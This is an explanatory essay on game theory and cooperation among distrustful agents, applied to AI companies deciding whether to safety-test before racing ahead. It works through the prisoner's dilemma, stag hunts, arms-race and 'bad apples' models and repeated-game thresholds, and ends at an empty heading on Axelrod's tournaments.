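# Whether cooperation is the default or the exception among advanced agents that distrust one another

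## What cooperation, trust, commitment and monitoring mean here

Suppose ten companies are developing advanced AI systems, and all ten would gain if each tested every system for dangerous behaviour before building the next. An accident at any one company could drive away the others' customers, and perhaps do them much greater harm. But testing takes months. A company that tests while a rival doesn't falls behind that rival and still bears the risk of an accident there. So each company has to guess what the other nine will do, and each fears that at least one will skip the tests.

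Researchers have studied problems like this since 1950 using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They still disagree about whether capable agents in this position cooperate unless something goes wrong, or only under special conditions. An agent here is anything that makes choices to pursue goals, such as a company, a state, or an AI system acting for either.

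The ten companies are invented, but their situation closely resembles a real one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

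### The vocabulary

*Cooperative development* means that several agents keep to a shared arrangement about what each builds, how fast, and how they share the risks and gains. For the ten companies, the arrangement is a single rule that nobody starts a new system before testing the last one. A company *defects* when it serves itself at the arrangement's expense, here by skipping the tests. Companies that keep the rule can still compete freely for customers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also allow for such competition. By their definition, AI companies cooperate if they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defect if they fail to. They concede that this split is crude, because investment in safety comes in degrees and a company can neglect it through bad judgement without meaning to break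 any agreement.

To *trust* a company is to rely on its testing without checking. To *distrust* it is to give real weight to the chance that it will break the arrangement, either when breaking it pays or whatever it pays. Distrust does not require a low opinion of anyone. A company that thinks a rival 90% likely to test, and worries about the other 10%, distrusts that rival. Askell and colleagues use the word "trust" for the probability itself, but it helps to keep the two apart, because a company can doubt its rival's honesty and cooperate all the same so long as somebody is watching. (Some game theorists accordingly model trust as a decision to monitor less.)

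*Monitoring* means observing, with more or less error, whether others keep to an arrangement. A company that counts the weeks between a rival's releases is monitoring that rival, but with a lot of error. *Verification* is monitoring whose results the parties to a formal agreement accept as evidence of compliance. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Their reports would count as verification once the companies or their governments agreed to be bound by them.

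A *commitment* is a way of binding one's own future conduct so that others can count on it. A public promise to test is a weak commitment, since a company that breaks it loses only some reputation. A large deposit that the company loses if it skips the tests is much stronger. Commitments can also be conditional, as when a company binds itself to test if and only if its rival does.

### Two games

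How much the companies need these devices depends on what each one gains and loses, as two small games show. The games have two companies, A and B, instead of ten, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B tests (cooperates) | B skips the tests (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips the tests (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

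If B tests, A gets 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A gets one point more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 2 if both had tested.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | B tests (cooperates) | B goes alone (defects) |
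|---|---|---|
| **A tests (cooperates)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes alone (defects)** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Going alone now brings a safe 3. Testing brings 4 if the other company tests as well and nothing if it does not.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has exactly one equilibrium, in which both companies skip the tests. Mutual testing is not an equilibrium, because either company could move from 2 to 3 by skipping the tests. In the stag hunt, mutual testing is an equilibrium, because a company that went alone would drop from 4 to 3. Both companies going alone is also an equilibrium, because a company that started testing by itself would drop from 3 to 0.

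Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, measures two motives for defecting separately. Greed is what an agent gains by defecting rather than cooperating when the other cooperates. Fear is the loss it avoids by defecting rather than cooperating when the other defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 3 − 2 = 1 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In the stag hunt, greed is 3 − 4 = −1 and fear is 3 − 0 = 3. Fear is therefore the only motive to defect in the stag hunt, as *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) notes in applying the game to groups of learning machines.

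### How sure a company has to be

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. In the stag hunt, testing is worth 4*p* to A on average and going alone is worth 3, so testing is the better choice when 4*p* > 3, or when *p* is above 75%. This value is the trust threshold. At 74%, a purely self-interested company goes alone, even though it prefers mutual testing to any other outcome and thinks its rival will probably test.

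Askell and colleagues' general rule is to compare the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting at a given *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, testing is worth 2*p*, while skipping is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Skipping is therefore worth exactly one point more at every value of *p*, even when a company is 100% confident that the other will test.

The 75% threshold depends on these payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race between states to build artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), treats the race as a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". Its example gives 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the betrayed cooperator. The threshold is then only one in nine, about 11%, and the paper infers that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still work. That inference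 depends heavily on the 0. The paper also assumes that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as among the worst things that can happen to them. If the betrayed cooperator's payoff is −20 instead and the others stay the same, the threshold rises to about 72%.

The number of partners matters even more. Suppose a company has ten partners, the arrangement works only if all ten test, and each decides independently with the same reliability *r*. The chance that all ten test is *r* to the tenth power, which has to exceed 75%, so each partner must be more than about 97.2% reliable. (With nine partners, as each of the ten companies has, the figure is 96.9%.) If each of the ten partners is 90% reliable, all ten test only 35% of the time. Testing is then worth about 1.4 on average, less than half of what the company gets by going alone. *Escaping the State of Nature* quotes David Hume on this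 problem, who thought it "impossible, that a thousand persons should agree in any such action".

Both assumptions in that calculation are strict, and relaxing either one makes the requirement much easier to meet. If the arrangement can survive one defector among the ten, with everyone else still getting 4, the required reliability falls to about 90%. The companies also may not decide independently. If all ten answer to the same regulator, or read the same alarming test results, they may well all test or all skip together. If their decisions always match, the threshold for the whole group returns to 75%.

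### What follows from the difference

In the stag hunt, distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, so anything that raises each side's confidence past the threshold is enough. Sometimes talk alone can do this. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) explains that if A announces it will cooperate and B believes it, B's best reply is to cooperate, and A then does best by keeping its word. The same announcement doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma. A company that intends to skip the tests gets 3 if it persuades its rival to test and 1 if it does not, so it has good reason to promise to test anyway, and its rival can't rely on the promise.

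Incentives also block cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so they have to change. Suppose both companies give a third party a deposit worth 2, which it keeps if the company skips the tests. Against a rival that tests, skipping now yields 1 and testing yields 2. Against a rival that skips, skipping yields −1 and testing yields 0, so testing is better in both cases. Any deposit above 1 would be enough if the third party caught every cheat. If it caught only half, the deposit would have to exceed 2, which is why commitment so often depends on monitoring. A law can change the payoffs for every company at once, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for one that includes speed limits on AI development.

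Verification alone does not change the payoffs, as *The Manhattan Trap* points out. In a stag hunt, it can still be enough to produce cooperation, because a company that can see its rival testing wants to test too. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, proof that the rival is testing only shows the company that it can collect 3 by not testing. Askell and colleagues conclude that the stag hunt is the easier problem, because every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, while only some adjustments that solve the stag hunt also solve the prisoner's dilemma.

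Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what a company would do if it were certain that all the others were slowing down. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the stag hunt equally well because it leaves out what a company would do if it were sure of the others.

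There may also be no dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A single round gives each player 2 if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe, so mutual restraint would leave both worse off, which game theorists call Deadlock. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe earn an average of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe average 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both once the risk exceeds about 13%. Two companies could disagree about whether there was anything to cooperate on solely because they estimated this risk differently.

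### Three senses of the question

The *default* is what happens when agents meet and nothing has been added to secure cooperation, such as a deposit or an inspector. People who ask whether cooperation is the default often confuse this question with two others, which can have different answers.

Calling cooperation the default sometimes means that it is the only stable outcome, or equilibrium. In a single prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is not an equilibrium, and in the stag hunt it is not the only one. Repeating a game tends to add equilibria. By the folk theorem, patient and well-informed agents who keep meeting can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome, and full cooperation is just one of these. Still, cooperation is the only equilibrium under some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment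 how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the race, racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, but lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range of risk, both are equilibria. When the risk is high, restraint is still an equilibrium, but all-out racing is not.

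The default is how agents actually behave, so when a game has more than one equilibrium, listing them does not show which one is the default. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), simulated learners, some of them modelled on human decision-making, played a one-off stag hunt. Most pairings settled on the stag, but pairs of AI agents settled on the hare, the safe but worse outcome, in every version tried. These learners are very simple and a poor guide to advanced systems, but they show that the same payoffs can produce different defaults in different agents. It is also hard to say when "nothing has been added". Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other's capabilities, and restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Somebody who counts that visibility as part of the ordinary situation will find more cooperation by default than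 somebody who counts it as a safeguard. The fact that agents would be better off cooperating is not evidence that they cooperate by default, since it is also true in the prisoner's dilemma.

We can learn little from past successes about whether cooperation is the default unless we also know what sustained each one. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes in which an industry polices itself. Observers generally rate the one in American nuclear power above the one in the chemical industry, possibly because the nuclear scheme is backed by a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Its success is therefore little evidence that rivals cooperate without enforcement. Failures are ambiguous too, since rivals who never reached an agreement may have distrusted each other or may have had nothing to gain from one.

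There are four positions on these questions. The first is that distrust makes cooperation the exception, because agents with no authority above them, as in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, defect for fear that others will. The second, held by many game theorists, is that self-interest can sustain cooperation without trust, because agents who expect to meet again could lose future gains by cheating. A third, newer view is that advanced AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways that people and states cannot, for instance by letting others inspect how they work. Clifton's agenda treats this as a serious possibility but does not assume it. The fourth is that agents have no fixed tendency to cooperate or defect, and that the rules under which they interact decide the outcome.

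## The case that distrust makes cooperation the exception

The best-known argument that distrust makes cooperation the exception is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes starts by claiming that people are roughly equal in power. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or by joining with others, so strength alone keeps nobody safe. Anyone who builds a good house can expect others to band together and take it, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next group. Hobbes concludes that there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", by which he means overpowering others before they become dangerous.

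He then adds a step that matters more for the modern versions of the argument. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Everyone else would happily live within modest bounds, but even a few conquerors force them to expand too, because they can't survive for long on defence alone.

Promises don't help much, because Hobbes thinks a promise binds people only through fear of what will happen if they break it, and there is little to fear without a common power to punish them. Yet Hobbes's people do not want this war. They have the preferences of players in the stag hunt, since his second law of nature tells each person to give up the freedom to attack others if, and only if, the others will do the same.

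Hobbes applies the argument to states as well. Kings have no one above them, so they face each other like gladiators, with forts on their borders and spies in each other's countries. In *De Cive*, he writes that in relations between cities even good men must defend themselves with deceit and violence. But in *Leviathan* he concedes that armed distrust between states does not cause the misery that individuals would suffer, because it protects the work of their subjects. Independent powers can evidently live fairly well beside one another in distrust for a long time. Hobbes would still call their condition war, since he defines war as a known readiness to fight, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. A decade without fighting between rivals therefore wouldn't contradict his argument.

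Hobbes doesn't say how many people must enjoy conquest before the rest should arm themselves against each other. If one person in a thousand does, it is not obvious that the other 999 should.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Three centuries later, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual fear could turn a small chance of attack into a large one between two sides that both reason correctly. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) imagines a homeowner going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the owner is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The owner knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot, and the burglar knows that too.

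Agents that aren't enemies can have the same problem. Schelling points out that two business partners, each slightly tempted to run off with the firm's money and slightly suspicious of the other, face the same payoffs as two armies that could launch surprise attacks. The ten AI companies that might skip their safety tests are in much the same position as the partners.

His first attempt to model the spiral failed because each side's fear of the other's fear added nothing to the danger. In the model, each side gets 1 if there is peace, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if the other side surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both sides know exactly what that chance is. If it is 20% for each, a side that plans to wait gets 0.64 on average when the other also plans to wait, and a side that attacks gets 0.40, so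 both wait. Since each can work out that the other will wait, neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20%. If the chance of an irrational attack by either side goes above 50%, the other side attacks at once, and so both do.

Schelling did find a spiral when he changed how the two sides decide. If people shoot from nerves, one person's nervousness makes the other more nervous, and the chance of shooting rises on both sides. Armies can get into a similar spiral without panicking. No warning system is perfect, so a side that grows more afraid of attack will set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence. It then becomes more likely to mistake a flock of seagulls for an attack and retaliate, which gives its rival a good reason to make its own alarm more sensitive.

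Schelling also found that a side can gain by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally. The other side will attack first, and both end up with 0. If the other side couldn't achieve surprise, attacking would gain it less, and the danger it could tolerate would rise from 50% to about 67%. Both sides would then wait and be better off. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

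### An arms race that almost nobody wants

In Schelling's first model, each side knows exactly what the other wants and how likely it is to go wrong. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) drops that assumption and shows that the spiral can arise between fully rational players. In the model, two states decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. The table gives one state's payoffs.

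| | Rival arms | Rival stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **State arms** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **State stays unarmed** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the state's cost of arming, *μ* is the gain from being armed when the rival isn't, and *d* is the loss from being caught unarmed. Both states know *μ* and *d*, but each knows only its own *c*. This cost includes money, political trouble and whatever else the leader wanted to do with the resources, so it can differ widely between states. The model treats the two states' costs as independent. For an AI company, "arming" could mean skipping the safety tests, and *c* would be the harm it expects to suffer as a result.

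A state whose cost is below *μ* arms whatever its rival does. A state whose cost is above *μ* likes mutual restraint best, but it will still arm if it is worried enough. Let *p* be the chance that the rival arms. Arming is then worth (1 − *p*)*μ* − *c* on average, and staying unarmed is worth −*pd*. So a state arms when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Everything depends on how far this rule spreads from the few states that always arm. Baliga and Sjöström's answer is what they call the multiplier condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of states whose cost is *c* or lower. The condition is that

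*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

Suppose a state with cost *c* expects to meet an armed rival only if the rival has a lower cost of arming. The chance of that is *F*(*c*), so the state's expected loss from staying unarmed is *F*(*c*) × *d*. If this loss is at least *c*, and arming also brings some small gain, the state arms. When the loss is at least *c* at every level of cost, no cost is high enough to stop the fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if this condition holds and *μ* is above zero, however slightly, the only equilibrium is one in which every state arms. If the condition fails and *μ* is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which some states stay unarmed.

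Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gain *μ* is 0.05 and the loss *d* is 1.2. *F*(*c*) then equals *c*, so the condition becomes 1.2*c* ≥ *c*, which is true. Only 5% of states have a cost below 0.05 and arm whatever the others do, while the remaining 95% would like nobody to arm.

But each of the 95% knows that it has a 5% chance of facing a state that always arms. With *p* = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2, or 0.1075, so states with costs up to 0.1075 also arm and the share rises to about 11%. Every state now faces an 11% chance of an armed rival, which raises the share to 17%. Further steps give 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69% and 84%, and at the ninth step everyone arms. This includes states with a cost of 1, which arm only if they think their rival is more than 83% likely to arm. The average payoff is −0.5, compared with 0 if nobody had armed.

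The loss from being caught unarmed affects this result much more than the number of aggressive states does. With a loss of 1.2, each extra percentage point of armed states raises the next cut-off by 1.15 points, so the process speeds up. With a loss of 0.8, the same 5% of states always arm, but each extra point raises the cut-off by only 0.75 points, and the share that arms goes from 5% to about 9%, then 12%, and finally settles at 20%. (This second case relaxes Baliga and Sjöström's assumption that *d* is larger than any state's cost, since states with costs above 0.8 would rather be caught unarmed than arm.) If we keep the loss at 1.2 and cut the gain to 0.001, so that only one state in a thousand always arms, the process still ends with everyone armed, but takes 29 steps instead of nine.

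This is the strongest support that Hobbes's claim about conquerors has received. It shows that conquerors can be as rare as we like, at least when being caught unprepared is bad enough. It also doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake, and mistakes would, if anything, help states avoid arming. A state that followed the reasoning for only three steps would expect a quarter of its rivals to arm, and most such states would then stay unarmed. States that reasoned better would follow it to the end and do worse.

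### Where the spread stops

For fear to spread in this model, states must be unsure how much their rivals dislike arming, across a wide range, and not just whether a rival is one of the rare aggressors. The fear spreads because there is always some state that is only slightly less inclined to arm than the ones already arming. Suppose the same 5% of states always arm, but every other state has a cost of at least 0.5. The first step still gives a cut-off of 0.1075, but none of the other states has a cost that low. Restraint by the other 95% is then an equilibrium, though it isn't guaranteed, because everyone arming is also an equilibrium. More generally, Baliga and Sjöström point out that the condition fails when each state is fairly sure of the other's cost.

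The spiral also depends on both states being uncertain about each other's costs. If one state's cost becomes public and is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which that state stays unarmed, along with every rival that isn't bound to arm anyway. With the numbers above, the cost must exceed 0.1075, as it does for 89% of states. So a state that could prove how much it dislikes arming would usually make restraint possible for both, even if it learned nothing about its rival.

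If proof is hard to get, states can try talking instead, but an aggressive state has as much reason as a peaceful one to say that it won't arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that the simplest honest arrangement, in which states with low arming costs announce that they are hawks and the rest announce that they are doves, cannot prevent the arms race at all. A state that called itself a hawk would only prompt the other side to arm, so hawks would claim to be doves.

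"Arms Races and Negotiations" describes an arrangement in which talking first can prevent an arms race. States with the lowest costs of arming say "dove" and then arm. States with high costs also say "dove", and stay unarmed if the other side says the same. Those in between say "hawk". If both sides say "hawk", both stay unarmed, because each has shown that it isn't one of the most aggressive states. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. The states in the middle accept this because they most want to avoid a mismatch, where one side arms and the other doesn't, and saying "hawk" guarantees that they will do the same thing as their rival. Because these states say "hawk", those that say "dove" have either the lowest costs or high ones, and the gap between the two groups stops fear from spreading.

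When the states that always arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race under this arrangement falls almost to zero. In the example it falls a good deal less. With a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 1.2, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives these results:

| Outcome | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state arms | 0% | 43% |
| One arms, the other is caught unarmed | 0% | 27% |
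| Both arm | 100% | 30% |

With a gain of 0.001, both states stay unarmed 85% of the time. That is much better than never, but the remaining risk is substantial given that only one state in a thousand is bound to arm. Some of the risk can't be removed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that any use of talk that keeps an arms race from being certain must sometimes leave a peaceful state unarmed against an aggressor. They cite the 1935 naval agreement, in which Germany promised to keep its fleet to 35% of Britain's, a limit Hitler did not intend to respect. A call for restraint is also weak evidence that a state is peaceful, since the most aggressive states send the same message as the most peaceful ones.

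Even if a good arrangement exists, the two sides may not use it. There is always another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says and both arm. Talk is also useless if the gain from arming alone is so large that most states would arm even against an unarmed rival. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which is one reason the possibility of a lasting lead matters so much.

Still, cheap talk weakens the argument from distrust considerably. An arms race is certain only if rivals don't talk or if they ignore what they hear, and rival states and companies do talk to each other. The argument then supports only the weaker claim that restraint becomes less likely as the loss from being caught unprepared grows and as rivals know less about each other's motives.

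### A few bad apples

The states in Baliga and Sjöström's model meet only once. People who expect cooperation usually reply with the folk theorem, since real rivals meet repeatedly and can punish each other later. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, show that this argument can fail in large anonymous groups, no matter how patient the players are.

The leading example is a population whose members meet in random pairs each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whom they are facing. In the 1990s, Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that cooperation can survive under these conditions if everyone cooperates until they see somebody defect, and from then on defects against everyone. A patient player doesn't defect, because a single defection would eventually ruin cooperation for the whole population. But Ellison himself recognized that if one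 player is "crazy" and always defects, cooperation collapses anyway.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no cleverer strategy would do much better. They assume that each player is either rational or a "bad" type who always defects.

Suppose a rational player imitates a bad type by defecting in every round. If the population has 50 bad types, play then goes exactly as it would with 51 bad types and no cheating. In a large population, 50 and 51 bad types are almost equally likely, so the other players can't treat 51 as a sign that someone has cheated. Her payoff from cheating is therefore very close to a real bad type's payoff. In equilibrium she must not gain by cheating, so bad types can't do much better than rational players. But whenever a rational player cooperates, bad types do better than she does in that round, because defecting gives a higher payoff against any partner. The two payoffs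 can stay close only if rational players cooperate very rarely.

This argument holds for any discount factor. Patience makes future cooperation more valuable, but a player who imitates a bad type benefits from that cooperation too. Better information about who did what doesn't help either when each player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how many others defect, because even if the group knows exactly who cheated, it can't punish the cheat more than anyone else.

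The theorem caps how often rational players can cooperate. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the cap is roughly four times the probability of the most likely number of bad types. The figures below assume that each player independently has a 5% chance of being bad.

| Players | Chance of the most likely number of bad types | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | no limit |
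| 100 | 18% | 71% of the time |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 7% |

The theorem therefore doesn't matter for ten companies, but it would for thousands of AI agents trading with strangers, or for an arrangement that had to cover every small developer in the world.

Bad types can be uninformed rather than malicious. Sugaya and Wolitzky also apply their method to a cartel, where the bad types can be firms that don't know the others are colluding and so produce the normal competitive amount. As the number of firms grows, the whole industry's profits fall to zero.

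### What the theorem requires

The proof assumes that the number of bad types has what Sugaya and Wolitzky call a smooth distribution, in which any given number is about as likely as that number plus one. If everyone knew instead that exactly 50 of 1,000 players were bad types, a fifty-first persistent defector would prove that a rational player had cheated, and the group could threaten to stop cooperating if that happened. Sugaya and Wolitzky's own example of a distribution that isn't smooth is a population known to have an even number of bad types, which they call rather artificial.

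A more realistic exception is a population with hardly any bad types. If the expected number is one, the probability of the most likely number of bad types stays near 37% however large the population becomes, and the cap disappears for the payoffs used here. The cap depends on the expected number of bad types and very little on their share of the population. A million players with 50 expected bad types face about the same 23% cap as a thousand players with 50. Screening out most bad types would therefore help a large group only if very few remained.

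The theorem also requires that a defector always do better than a cooperator in the same population. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma but not of the stag hunt. In the stag hunt from the previous section, a cooperator who meets random partners, 5% of whom always go alone, gets 3.8 on average, while someone who goes alone gets 3, so cooperation can easily survive a few players who never cooperate. The two formal arguments therefore apply to different situations. Fear can destroy cooperation between players who mostly want it, while a few constant defectors destroy it in large groups whose members are all tempted to defect.

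### When the group can single out a defector

The argument depends most on the assumption of anonymity, as Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge. If players can recognise their partners, each pair can cooperate until one of them defects and never again after that. Bad types then spoil only their own relationships. But in a large population any two players rarely meet, so the threat of losing one partner is weak. With the payoffs used here, and partners known to be rational, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.9 among ten players and 0.999 among a thousand.

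If the whole group can see everyone's record and shuns anyone who has defected on a cooperator, a discount factor just over 0.51 is enough to deter defection, whether the group has ten members or a million. A defector gains one point now but loses an average of 0.95 points in every later round, because 95% of the partners it meets would otherwise have cooperated with it. This assumes a perfect record, and noisy monitoring makes deterrence much harder.

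Shunning works in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperation is something one player does for another. Many arrangements instead aim at a benefit that everybody shares, and a group can't easily exclude one member from it. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) examines this case. Each player can either shirk or work, and working benefits everyone else but leaves the worker worse off. Players know who did what and can send each other money, so it seems they could reward those who work.

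Members of a large group with bad types can't sustain cooperation by paying one another. These payments add nothing to the group's total, and a small transaction fee slightly reduces it. Someone who neither works nor pays still gets the shared benefit, so she always ends up better off than the average member. Sugaya and Wolitzky call such an action "population dominant". They prove that if bad types take a population dominant action, then in a large enough group rational players almost always take it too, because a rational player can pass for one more bad type, and bad types do better than average.

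Fines work where rewards fail because a fine that a shirker cannot refuse to pay leaves her below the average and takes less from everyone else. This gives rational players a reason to distinguish themselves from the bad types. The argument is close to Hobbes's conclusion, because somebody has to be able to collect the fine, but it requires less than he thought. The group only needs some way to make a defector worse off than its other members, and if shunning does that, the group doesn't need a ruler.

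Rewards can also work if the money comes from outside. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a single payer with ample funds, or a set of payers whom everyone knows to be rational, who pay each worker only if she works. Rational workers then always work. If each payer might be one who never pays, the scheme fails as the numbers grow. A government could be the outside payer for AI companies by subsidising safety testing, if the companies were confident that it would pay.

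Safety testing lies somewhere between the shared benefit and the private exchange. A test that prevents a disaster protects everyone, including a company that skipped its own tests, but companies can also do things for one another that they could withhold from a cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a mixed case of this sort. With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates loses 1, gives its partner 2, and also gives a benefit *X* to each of the other players. A shunned defector still collects *X* whenever other pairs cooperate. If *X* is above 0.5, the defector does better than the average member, and Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that cooperation must fail in a large group.

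That conclusion looks too strong. A player collects the same *X* from other pairs whether or not it is shunned, but only a player in good standing gains a net 1 point each time it cooperates with a willing partner. A patient player who knows that everyone can see its record therefore has good reason not to defect. The paper extends its theorem to this example because the effect of one extra bad type supposedly shrinks exponentially as the group grows. But its authors' 2020 formulas imply that, when bad types are independent, the effect shrinks only as the inverse square root of the group's size, which is too slow when the total benefit grows in proportion to the group. Shunning can still sustain such an arrangement, but only if its members have something of value to withhold. For example, ten companies that shared nothing except a lower risk of disaster would have no way to shun one that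 skipped its tests.

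## The case that self-interest sustains cooperation without trust

The argument that distrust undermines cooperation is weakest when two agents keep meeting and each can see what the other did last time. Each then needs to believe only that the other can work out what it would lose in later rounds by cheating, not that the other is honest.

### The one-half threshold

Suppose companies A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every three months, with no fixed end and the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A knows that B follows *grim trigger*, a strategy in which B tests in every round until A skips the tests, after which B never tests again.

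A's best choice depends on its discount factor, *δ*. A point in the next round is worth *δ* points to A now, a point in the round after that is worth *δ*², and so on. The factor can be below 1 because A is impatient, or because there may not be a next round. If A is perfectly patient but sees a 10% chance that the game will end after each round, *δ* is 0.9.

If A always tests, it gets

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

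If A skips the tests now, it gets 3 once. B then skips for ever, so the best A can do is to skip as well and collect 1 a round:

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Testing is at least as good when 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, or *δ* ≥ ½.

Cheating gains A one point now but loses it one point in every later round. At a discount factor of one half, those later losses add up to exactly one point. This threshold is low. Even if a coin toss after each round decided whether the two ever met again, the expected losses would be enough to deter cheating.

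The threat is also believable, because B would carry it out for purely selfish reasons. Once A has cheated, B expects A to keep skipping, and in that case B gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing.

The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If defecting on a cooperator brought 5 instead of 3, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75. The threshold also rises if B is slow to notice. With the payoff at 3, a company that can cheat undetected for *k* rounds stays honest only if *δ* to the power *k* is at least one half. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is sustainable with a delay of six rounds but not seven. A round is therefore best thought of as the time it takes to catch a cheat, which could be long for secret AI development.

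*Tit for tat* is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. When both players use it, the threshold is again one half, because a company that cheats once gains 1 now and gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round. But this threat is harder to believe, because when the players are patient enough for it to deter cheating, B would rather not carry it out. If B retaliates, the two take turns cheating each other and B gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If B keeps cooperating instead, it gets 2 every round, which is worth more whenever *δ* is above one half.

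### What the folk theorem promises

The folk theorem generalises this result. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round whatever the other does. By the theorem, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, any pair of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium, as long as it gives both players more than 1 and some pattern of play could produce it.

The standard version assumes that the game has no known last round and that players see each other's actions without error. With more than two players, the general proofs also require a way to punish one player without hurting the punishers just as much.

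"Almost any mutually beneficial outcome" includes some that hardly look like cooperation. Suppose B tests in every round while A skips the tests in four rounds out of ten. A then averages 2.4 per round and B averages 1.2. B is exploited but still does better than under permanent mutual defection, so a patient B will accept this if it expects any protest to end the arrangement.

Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. If each company expects the other to skip the tests forever, each does best by skipping them. This is the most serious objection to the argument from self-interest, because patience then makes cooperation possible without making it the default.

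It also brings trust back in. A doesn't know whether B will use grim trigger or defect whatever happens. Let *p* be the probability A gives to grim trigger. Comparing A's average payoffs from grim trigger and from constant defection shows that A should cooperate if *p* is above (1 − *δ*)/*δ*:

| Discount factor | How sure A must be that B will cooperate as long as A does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
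| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which players need less trust to cooperate as they become more patient. At a discount factor of exactly one half, A would need complete confidence in B. At 0.9, A should try cooperating even if it thinks B is 85% likely to be a permanent defector. A loses one point by finding out, but if B turns out to cooperate, A gains one point in every round after the first. In this sense, self-interest can sustain cooperation without trust, but only if the discount factor is well above one half.

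### Axelrod's tournaments

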